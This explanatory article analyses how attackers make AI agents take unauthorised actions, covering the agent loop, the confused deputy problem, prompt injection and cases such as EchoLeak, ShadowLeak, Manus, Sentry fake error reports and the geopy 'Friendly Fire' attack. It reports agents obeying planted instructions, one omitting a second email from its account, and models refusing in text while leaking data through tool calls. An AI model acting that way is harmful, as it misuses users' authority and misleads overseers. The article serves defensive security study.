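# How attackers make AI agents and AI-enabled software carry out unintended actions

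## How does a model's output become an action?

Attacks on AI agents and AI-enabled software make a system send a message, run a program, move money or take some other action for someone who has no right to request it. The attacker can often do this without breaking into anything, by leaving text where the system will read it, because the system already has the permissions the attacker lacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post first published in January 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, covers one family of these attacks under the name "agent hijacking". It treats them as the latest form of an old computer security weakness, in which a system doesn't clearly separate its trusted instructions from outside data.

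The program at the centre of such a system is a large language model, or model for short, which only takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model can write a sentence about sending an email, but another program has to send it.

That other program is the harness. It assembles the model's input, picks out the parts of the reply that ask for something to happen, runs them and returns the results. Such a request is a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a function and its arguments. The example in OpenAI's *Function calling* is a question about the weather in Paris. The model returns the name of a weather function with "Paris" as the location, the application's own code looks up the temperature, and a second request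 to the model carries the answer. (The vocabulary is loose. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "harness" for the code that runs the loop and calls the standing instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing.)

The model receives a description of what a tool does and what arguments it takes, and later the result, but never the code behind the tool. These descriptions are text too. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the highest-ranking part of the input, in a syntax it trained the model on. Models also learn to write well-formed calls through training. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, such as those for shell commands and file editing.

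The harness usually belongs to the application's developer, so the developer's code stands between the model's request and its execution. For web search, web page retrieval and some code execution, however, Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the application receives a reply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Developers created these tools between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions.

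### The agent loop, with an example

An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output determines each next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

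*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, supplies a simple request to follow through the loop: a user asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. Suppose that the company running the assistant has connected it to the user's files and mailbox, and has given it two tools, `search_files` and `send_email`. The run then goes roughly like this:

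1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one moment. Here that means the company's instructions, the two tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The model returns a call to `search_files` with the argument "quarterly report". So far nothing has happened outside the model.
3. The harness runs the search with an access token for the user's file store. Back come a file name, an identifier and the text of the document.
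4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model returns a call to `send_email`, with Alice as the recipient and the file identifier as the attachment.
6. The harness passes the call to the mail server with the user's credentials, and the server delivers the message. A copy of the report is now in Alice's inbox.
7. The harness appends the server's confirmation. The model returns a short message telling the user that the report has gone to Alice, with no further tool call, and the loop ends.

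The action happens at step 6, and the sentence at step 7 only describes it. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it tests agents. If an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic checks whether a reservation exists in the database. An attacker's success likewise depends on what changed in the system, regardless of the agent's final message.

Step 5 depends on the file's identifier, which the user never gave and the agent got only from the search in step 3. The harness therefore has to let outside content shape the next call, or the task fails. This makes agents hard to protect, because a defence that blocked all tool results would also stop the agent from doing the task. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* bases much of its argument on this problem. If the document had contained a line asking for a copy to be sent to another address, the model would have received that line at step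 4 with the rest of the text.

Material that enters the context also tends to stay there. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, unchanged, with the latest items added at the end. A document that the agent read early in a task therefore remains in the input until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. Messages in the input have roles, which are, in descending order of priority, system, developer, user and assistant. But a message's role does not always identify who wrote its contents. In the message format that Anthropic documents, tool results are returned in a marked block inside a message with the user role, so a stranger's document and the user's own request can arrive under the same role. NIST finds that current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the data for the task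 in a single input.

### Software that acts on a model's reply in fixed steps

Many programs use a model without letting it choose which steps to take. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer set in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. AI-enabled software is a workflow because it is an ordinary program that passes data to a model and acts on the reply in fixed steps.

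A model's text can become an action without an agent loop or a formal tool call. For example, a program might answer managers' questions about a sales database. It puts each question into a prompt with the names of the tables, the model returns a database query, and the program runs the query and displays the rows. If the program's database account can delete records, a deletion command in the model's reply will delete them. Even a one-word reply can trigger an action. One workflow that Anthropic describes sorts customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and sends each kind to a different process. If the refund process pays out automatically, a customer receives money whenever the model labels their message a refund request.

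For an attacker, the two designs differ in how much the model's output determines. A programmer could build the Alice task as fixed software in which the user enters the recipient's address in a form, the program searches the files, the model picks the search result that looks most like a quarterly report, and the program emails that file to the address. A manipulated reply could then send Alice the wrong file, which might be harmful, but it could not change the recipient. In the agent version, the model's output determines the file, the recipient, and whether anything is sent.

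The reason to accept that exposure is that agents are useful. Anthropic recommends them for open-ended problems where nobody can plan the steps in advance, but advises developers to prefer the simplest design that works, partly because errors can compound when an agent runs autonomously.

### Whose authority a tool call uses

Even the small Alice task involves several parties. The model developer trained the model. The operator, here the company running the assistant, deploys the system and sets its instructions, tools and permissions. The user makes the request. Third-party authors wrote the files, emails and web pages that the system reads, usually without an AI reader in mind. An attacker may be the user or one of these third-party authors, and wants the system to take an action that the attacker has no right to.

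Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the endpoints, which are the services that carry out the calls. Legitimate authority starts with the user and should narrow as it passes down. The operator also limits it, since a user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids. Third-party authors rightly have no layer, because nobody delegated any authority to them. Their text comes in through the endpoints. For instance, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but the inbox can contain anything strangers choose to send. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and to consult both whenever it decides on a tool call.

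In the Alice task, the search and the email use the user's rights to read their own files and send mail in their own name. The operator stored the credentials and connected the tools. The request covers both calls because the user asked the agent to find the report and send it to Alice. The search result supplied only the identifier needed to complete an action the user had already requested. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls this "runtime instantiation" and uses "action induction" for content that itself calls for an action, such as a line asking for a second copy to be sent elsewhere. Neither kind of influence provides "execution authorization", the permission to carry out a call. In this task, only the user gave that permission.

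The credentials do not record that difference. A token for a mailbox commonly works for any recipient, so the mail server would accept a message to a stranger as readily as one to Alice. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, this is the gap between authentication and authorization. A valid token establishes which agent is calling, but not that the user wanted this particular email sent.

Operators can also connect an agent to tools through their own accounts, which can give the agent rights that the user does not have. For example, a shop's support assistant might have access to a refund system that customers cannot open. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how adversaries may use such an agent to reach tools they could not otherwise use.

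Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), long before language models existed. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

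Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could check for the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the list would grow. The code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy said the compiler "serves two masters" because it held some authority from the customer and some from the company, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. A program with legitimate authority that someone else leads it to misuse is called a confused deputy. Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

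An agent is in the compiler's position when its harness holds the user's token and its context contains a stranger's text. The parallel is imperfect because the compiler expected a file name and always handled it the same way, while an agent takes in free text that mixes facts with instructions, and its output can vary between runs. Even so, Surapani and colleagues regard planted text as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which the agent acts on content from an endpoint with the user's authority. They conclude that systems need to check authority when a call is made, whatever the model's training achieves.

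### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is getting a model to follow instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions in, as when a customer tells a shop's assistant to disregard the shop's refund rules. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. NIST uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions. A jailbreak, by contrast, is input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing instructions for making a weapon.

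The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up as part of a database command. He defines it as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input, a definition that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. By this definition, coaxing forbidden text out of a model on its own is jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms.

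Some standard references still classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning counts it as a kind of direct prompt injection, but Willison calls this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Pillar Security, a security vendor, says in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that the widely used lists from OWASP and MITRE also put jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar concedes that this has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input.

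For attacks that end in an action, Willison's distinction is more useful. The assistant in the Alice example is meant to send email, and a call that mailed the report to a stranger would have the same form as the call that mailed it to Alice. The attacker therefore has no trained refusal to overcome, unless the developer has specifically trained the model to resist planted text. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets the output they asked for, whereas the victim of an indirect injection is a user who asked for something else and may never see the text that caused the action. An attacker can also combine the two techniques by planting an instruction for an action the model would ordinarily refuse and adding a jailbreak to overcome the refusal.

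## How does triggering an action differ from generating harmful content?

An action takes effect as soon as software carries it out, whereas harmful content does most of its damage when someone later decides to act on it (abuse is an exception, since reading it can hurt). If a chatbot is persuaded to write instructions for a weapon, someone still has to read them, find the materials and build it. An agent that is persuaded to email a confidential report to a stranger leaks the report without anyone having to do anything more.

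Several other differences follow from this:

| | Harmful content | Triggered action |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act next | A person who reads the text and uses it | Nobody, since software runs the call |
| Whose authority it uses | The reader's own | The user's or operator's, through credentials the system holds |
| Chance to stop or undo it | Anyone can withhold or ignore the text before using it | Certain only before the call runs; afterwards it depends on the action |
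| What a filter can see | Usually the harmful text itself | Often an ordinary call, harmful only because nobody entitled to request it did so |
| How to judge success | Read the text | Inspect what changed in the system |

These are tendencies, and reversibility varies most. A user can delete an unwanted calendar entry but can't undo the disclosure of a report that a stranger has read, and text that thousands of people have copied is also hard to withdraw. An action usually takes effect before anyone has time to think about it. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, point out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, while a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences the moment it executes.

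### Harmless words that cause a harmful action

Suppose that in the Alice task, an outsider has added a line to the quarterly report asking for a copy to be sent to an address outside the company. After reading the report, the model returns two calls to `send_email`, one for Alice and one for the outsider. The mail server accepts both. The agent then tells the user that it sent the report to Alice, which is true, but doesn't mention the second email.

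A filter that looks for violence, abuse or dangerous instructions would find none here. The report is an ordinary business document, the planted line resembles a typical office note, and both emails are polite messages with an attachment. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would also have little to refuse. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe such attacks as a series of steps like those of malware. They note that an attacker may not need the jailbreaking step if the planted text asks for something the model would do anyway.

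The same line could be legitimate. If the user had asked the agent to send the report to Alice and to anyone named in its distribution note, the agent would be right to make the same second call. The document and the two calls would be identical in both runs. Only the user's request would differ, so a filter that doesn't check the request cannot tell the runs apart.

Some evidence suggests that models also resist bland requests less. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) planted instructions in the tool results of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2. Without a defence, the agent carried out 56.9% of the attacks that called for plainly consequential actions, such as transferring money or unlocking a smart lock. It carried out 88.67% of the attacks aimed at stealing data, which mostly used query tools such as an email search. They attribute the gap to safety training that makes the model more cautious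 with high-stakes tools. That explanation is plausible, but the two groups of attacks used different tools, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Both rates are also inflated, because the researchers had instructed the agent to execute any command it found in a tool result.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether a model's refusals in text carry over to its tool calls. If they reliably did, developers could judge the safety of tool calls by testing text alone. The experiment covered six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The harmful requests came from the user, so it tested refusal rather than resistance to planted text. Each model had mock tools for work in a regulated field such as pharmaceuticals or finance, and the user asked for data that the model should not have fetched. Pattern matching identified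 refusals in the final message, and fixed rules checked every tool call.

All six models sometimes refused in their text but made the forbidden tool call in the same run. When the operator's instructions urged the model to use its tools, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals were accompanied by a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Explicit safety instructions reduced the problem, but 219 such runs remained across the six models. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the actual social security number or password in the tool call's arguments, so anyone monitoring only the text would have concluded that the model had protected the data.

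"Refusal" can mean declining to make a tool call or declining to reveal the result afterwards. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after all tool calls had finished, so a model that fetched patient records and then declined to reveal them could count as refusing. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that open-weight models declined a request after they had already issued the retrieval call. A late refusal can still keep the records from the person who asked, but it would not stop a payment that had already been made. Cartagena and Teixeira also used mock tools, and in four of the six fields they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden, so their results measure what the models attempted, not what a real system would have allowed.

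In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on five smaller open models. They gave each model the same harmful requests in plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the second version of each request named specific tools. Some of the scoring rules were also based on suspicious words, such as "bypass", in a call's arguments, so actions were still judged partly on text.

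A low rate of unsafe calls can be misleading too. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of the five models, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. These percentages apply only to these models and tests, and newer models may do better or worse. The lesson for evaluation depends less on the exact figures, because a good score on refusing in text doesn't establish that a model's actions are safe.

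### Influence and permission

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, the August 2026 paper that supplied the Alice task, gives the distinction a formal shape. Let *c* be a tool call and *O* a tool result that the model has read. Induced(*c*, *O*) means that *O* influenced the model to propose *c*. Permitted(*c*) means that the call has authority under the user's request and the legitimate steps taken so far. Execute(*c*) means that the call reaches the real tool. In slightly simplified notation, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* then states:

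- Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted(*c*)
- Violation = Execute(*c*) ∧ ¬Permitted(*c*)

A violation occurs when a call runs without permission, and the fact that a tool result led to the call doesn't make it permissible. In the attacked task, the document influenced both emails by supplying the file for Alice's and the whole idea of the outsider's. Only the outsider's email was a violation, so a document's influence on a call isn't enough to make the call a violation.

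A call run without permission is a violation whether or not untrusted content induced it. An agent that mistakenly sends the report to the wrong Alice has therefore committed a violation, even though nobody attacked it. A successful indirect prompt injection is a violation induced by untrusted content. If the model proposes the second email but the harness rejects it, no violation has occurred, and the paper doesn't count the attempt as a successful attack. Cartagena and Teixeira would count the proposed email as a forbidden call. Success rates from the two kinds of study therefore can't be compared without checking what each one measured.

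Deciding what is permitted is harder. Under the paper's rule, a tool result may fill in the details of an authorised task, as the file identifier did for Alice's email. It may not, on its own, expand what the task authorises by adding an operation or recipient, widening the scope, or causing a new outside effect. For example, an email address listed as contact information is data, but a request to forward the report to that address proposes a new recipient.

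An agent can exceed the authority the user gave it even when it uses only approved tools. Gong and Deng separate attacks that make the agent call an unrelated tool from attacks that change the arguments of the right one. If a user asks for a summary and the agent sends an email, it has called an unrelated tool. If the user asks it to delete a temporary folder and it deletes a system folder, only the argument is wrong. The second email in the Alice task is similar to the folder case because the user did ask the agent to send an email, but not to that person.

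An agent may use the right tool and the right destination but still send data it shouldn't. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to prepare a product offer and gave them a customer profile containing age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In a planted memo, the researchers claimed that the job required these details. The models copied protected details into the tool call in 40 of the 90 sessions in which an explicit policy restricted their use. The models were allowed to read the profile but not to pass those fields on. A filter on the final reply could have missed the details because they were in the call's arguments. The profiles were synthetic and the researchers captured the calls locally, so the experiment shows what the models would have sent, not an actual leak.

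Two situations are hard cases for the definition. In the first, the user gives only Alice's name, and the agent looks up her address in a shared directory where an attacker has changed the entry. The directory contains no planted instruction, and the address looks like a detail the task needs. The report still goes to a stranger, which the user never permitted. This is a violation under the formula, but *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes attacks that work purely through false data from the scope of the defence it builds on these definitions.

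The other situation is delegation. A user can tell an agent to do whatever an email asks, which gives the sender some authority. The paper excludes this kind of unconditional delegation but includes cases where outside content selects only data within limits the user set. A request such as "deal with my inbox" falls between the two. The formula can't settle it, because someone has to decide what the user meant before assigning a value to Permitted. I think that is the main weakness of the formal account, though it does correctly show that the disagreement is about what the user permitted.

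### EchoLeak: a reply that sent data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot had no ability to send email itself, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note in their reconstruction of the attack, so the data had to leave another way:

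1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. They read as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model wrote a reply that included an image. The image's web address pointed towards the attacker's server and contained sensitive information from the context.
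4. The employee's browser tried to load the image as it displayed the reply. The request passed through a Microsoft Teams service that the page's security rules allowed, and the information arrived at the attacker's server as part of the address.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the company confirmed no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Ravia presents the attack as the first of its kind, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products.

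EchoLeak was an action in practical terms, although it doesn't fit a definition that requires a tool call to send the data. The model only wrote a reply, and the browser carried out the action. Nobody had to make a decision after the reply appeared, and the information came from files that the employee could open and the attacker could not. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected resources, which is the confused deputy problem again. "Execute" therefore has to cover any software that acts on a model's output, including software whose developers thought it only displayed that output.

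An earlier version of the attack used a link instead of the image, so the employee had to click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that also required a click. I would still count these leaks as unauthorised actions, although they look more like harmful content because a person is tricked into performing the last step. Someone who clicks has chosen to open a page, but doesn't know that the address contains company data and so hasn't agreed to disclose it.

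An attack called ShadowLeak produced much the same result through an ordinary tool. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to a Gmail account and could browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how a crafted email contained instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The agent made that request from the service's own machines, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers might have seen nothing.

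### Code that runs automatically

*Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that solves complex mathematical problems. A user submits a problem, a model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code and returns the answer. An attacker could submit input that leads the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

In a chat window, that code would be content that a programmer could read, notice the database command in and decline to run. The developer of the maths application has in effect decided in advance to run whatever the model writes. Because the text can be identical in both cases, you have to know what the surrounding software will do with an output to classify it as content or action.

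The developer may not realise such a path exists. Microsoft (2026) found one in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, where a single prompt could start the calculator program on the machine running the agent. The calculator is harmless, but an attacker who can start one program can probably start others. Microsoft wrote that once a model has tools, only a "thin line" separates a content security problem from code execution.

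These cases also show why permission can't rest on the user's request alone. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* assumes that the user is trustworthy, but the maths application's attacker is its user, and did ask for the database to be encrypted. The operator only permitted customers to have problems solved. Permission to run code is also too broad a category to be useful, since the legitimate calculation and the attack both run code, so a judgement about either one has to consider what the code does.

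### A false summary that a person believes

In July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) reported a demonstrated attack on the email assistant in Google's Gemini for Workspace. An attacker hides instructions in an email, for example as white text on a white background. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini adds a security warning that appears to come from Google. In TechBriefly's (2025) example, the warning claimed that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and listed a support number to call. Google said it had seen no evidence of the attack in the wild.

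This is prompt injection, but it isn't a triggered action, because nothing happens to the password or the account until the recipient picks up the phone and acts with their own authority. In their study, Gong and Deng exclude attacks that only alter text for much the same reason. A filter for harmful content might still miss the summary, since a real security warning would use the same words. The summary is harmful because it is false and the reader has a reason to trust it.

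If a program read the summary and reset any account described there as compromised, the false sentence would trigger an action with no person involved. The problem is less obvious when a user has to approve the action. Suppose an agent describes an outgoing message as "the report for Alice" and the user approves it, but it goes to the outsider. The system has a record of consent, but the user consented only to the message the agent described.

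## How do attackers get their instructions into an AI system?

To make an AI system take an action, an attacker first has to get text into the model's input, and how hard that is depends on where the text goes. Anyone can email an agent that reads an inbox, but changing a coding assistant's software requires access to its maker's source code. The routes below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to access: content an agent reads during a task, data in the victim's own work systems, material the agent is inspecting, tools it is connected to, and the software on the victim's machine.

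Attacks can also be sorted by the component at risk, such as an agent's memory or its tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) groups 116 papers this way because an attack's type doesn't tell a designer where to put a defence. Sorting by access instead shows who could carry out the attack. A planted line reaches the context as text whether it is in an email or a tool's description, but any stranger can write the email, while changing the description requires control of the tool.

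### Content read during a task

In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker can plant instructions in material an application is likely to fetch, without touching the application itself. They named this indirect prompt injection and tested it on Bing's chat assistant, which was then new, and on applications they had built themselves. Early discussion of prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

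Three years later the same route worked against Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account and run code on a server. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported the attack in October 2026. Researchers at Salt Labs, a security research group, began by emailing a hidden instruction to an inbox that Manus could read. Manus recognised the instruction as malicious and told the user. The researchers concluded that Manus had started to follow the instruction and that a separate safety mechanism had interrupted it. This is an inference, because it is hard to tell from outside whether that happened or the model simply read the instruction and reported it. Their conclusion suggested trying an instruction the safety mechanism wouldn't recognise.

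They disguised their text in several ways, and the one that worked was a rare method of writing JavaScript with very few distinct characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text and display it. In doing so, it ran the text as code, which executed a basic statement on the server. Manus warned the user only after the code had run.

This was possible because Manus could both read mail from strangers and run code without asking. Each permission is reasonable for an agent that handles email and solves problems by programming. The test statement did nothing harmful, and TechRadar describes no stolen mail, but an attacker who can run one statement can usually go on to do something worse. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and says the technique no longer works. It also says that checks on prompts and model behaviour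 aren't enough, and that security has to cover what an agent does in the systems it can reach.

In the Manus case, the agent may have run the attacker's code only to find out what the email said, rather than to follow an instruction. A model trained to ignore commands in emails could still make that mistake.

An attacker can reach an agent that browses the web without knowing the victim's address. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* describes a demonstration by the security firm NebuSec against Muse, Meta's personal agent. A malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories from Muse with no approval prompt, and an extended version could have reached the credentials Muse held for connected accounts. NebuSec ran the demonstration in a laboratory and says the Muse team has since fixed every weakness the firm reported. If an agent with a memory saves planted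 text, that text can affect an unrelated task weeks later.

A seller who controls only the text attached to its own product may have the least access of any attacker tested so far. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant built on GPT-5 three suitable products for each task and let the seller of one add directions to its own entry. The seller, who knew nothing about the user, gave the assistant generic directions to keep the product in focus and connect it to whatever the user needed. The assistant then added personal reasons drawn from information it was allowed to read. Compared with neutral text, these directions raised the rate at which users chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments.

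Other language models played the users, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often real people would give in. A person also makes the final choice, as with the false Gemini warning, unless the assistant can buy things without asking.

### Work data that looks internal

People expect email from strangers. They're less likely to expect a stranger's text in their company's own error log, where Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, put it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. When a page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report, so the page has to contain a key that permits sending. Anyone can find the key in the page's source code. The key only allows its holder to submit reports and not to read them, and Sentry documents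 it as safe to publish. That was sensible when the reader of a false report was a programmer. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and submits an invented error. The report includes a command, in a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve the problem.
2. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
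3. The agent fetches the errors through a connector that Sentry provides, and the invented error arrives with the real ones.
4. The agent runs the command, which downloads the attacker's software and starts it on the developer's machine.

The harmful permission is the agent's ability to run commands with the developer's own rights, which puts cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code within the attacker's reach. A read-only connection to Sentry wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent only needed to read from Sentry.

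This planted command also fits the task much better than the request to copy the quarterly report to an outsider. The developer asked the agent to find out how to fix an error, and the attacker supplied what looked like the answer, since real fixes often involve installing a package. To notice the problem, the agent would have to check where the advice came from, and the error report gives it no reliable way to do that.

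Tenet Security found 2,388 exposed organisations. According to Forkast, these are organisations with valid keys that would accept a false report, found by passive searching, which is only the first step of the attack. The count would therefore include organisations whose developers never connect an agent to Sentry. The success rate is less certain. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives 85% in controlled tests and names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as the hijacked agents, while Forkast gives 85% for Claude Code alone. Tenet Security also writes that more than 100 agents acted on its injected errors, but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* changes this to assistants at more than 100 companies, which is a different count. The mechanism is well described and there's little reason to doubt it, but the numbers all come from a vendor with a product to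 sell.

The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem in June 2026, declined to fix it at the root because it was "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string, which an attacker can change. Sentry has a point, because its service exists to accept arbitrary text from unknown browsers, and it can't tell which crashes really happened. But it could mark the fields that outsiders can write before it passes them to an agent. That might not be enough by itself, since the agents ran the code in tests even when they had instructions to ignore untrusted data.

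Attackers can also plant instructions in public bug trackers. NetworkTigers' *7 cases where AI agents acted on input nobody verified*, a summary on an equipment reseller's blog, describes a test by Pillar Security on an agent that sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Text planted in a report led the agent to read credentials from its working environment and publish them in the public report. The arrival of the report was enough to start the agent, whereas the Sentry attack required a developer to ask for help.

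### Material under inspection

Code under security review may well be hostile, and the reviewer knows it. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, shows that attackers could still use such code to hijack the coding agents checking it. The institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, named the attack Friendly Fire.

Its researchers took geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographic locations, and added a few files. A note in the documentation recommended a security check that came with the library. The check mentioned several well-known testing tools, but it also started a disguised program that would give an attacker control of the machine. The researchers placed the source code of a harmless program beside the disguised one, so that the two would appear to belong together. None of geopy's own code called the malicious program. A user then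 asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder. The agent read the documentation, examined the check, judged it safe and ran it.

The attack relied on the agent's permission to approve its own commands. A coding agent can require the user's approval before running anything risky, but this repeatedly interrupts long tasks. Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review" leave many of these decisions to a classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and unsafe. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes as safer alternatives to letting the agent run without any checks. In the attack, the user received no approval request and didn't have to confirm that they trusted the folder, which earlier attacks through configuration files had required.

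The researchers developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the official library, and in others Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway.

More obvious instructions are less effective. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete all the jqwik tests and code in a project. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected and halted it, but other agents didn't. The geopy note was less obvious, and neither Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.5 found it when the researchers asked them directly whether the library contained any prompt injection. This is understandable, since documentation normally tells readers which commands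 to run, and an agent that ignored all such advice would struggle to install or test anything.

The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. It also stopped the demonstration once the program was running, without trying to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the programs run inside it.

The attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. The researchers contacted them anyway, but no specific fix followed. The AI Now Institute recommends keeping agents that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems away from untrusted data. It also rejects human approval as a remedy, arguing that people who approve commands all day stop reading them. It believes that no change to the model can remove the flaw, but one exploit against two products can't support so broad a claim. The experiment does show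 that the agent's own judgement and the classifier's were not a dependable barrier in these modes. Running the agent on a disposable machine with no credentials would leave an attacker far less to steal. The researchers reply that sandboxes have had flaws too, and cite two in Claude Code's, but they didn't combine either with their attack.

An agent can start an inspection without anyone asking it to. GitHub Actions runs scripts automatically when a project changes, and several companies sell agents that work inside it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three of these agents, including Anthropic's security reviewer, and could make them give up keys and tokens. Anthropic paid him $100 and GitHub paid $500, while Google's payment is undisclosed. None of the companies published an advisory, so people running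 older versions had no warning.

### Tool descriptions and connected servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connection standard that Sentry's connector uses, gives outsiders another way to put text into a model's context. An MCP "server" is a program that offers tools to an agent. When the harness connects, the server supplies the tool descriptions that go into the model's context, and it later carries out any calls and returns the results. Whoever runs the server therefore writes both the descriptions and the results that the model reads.

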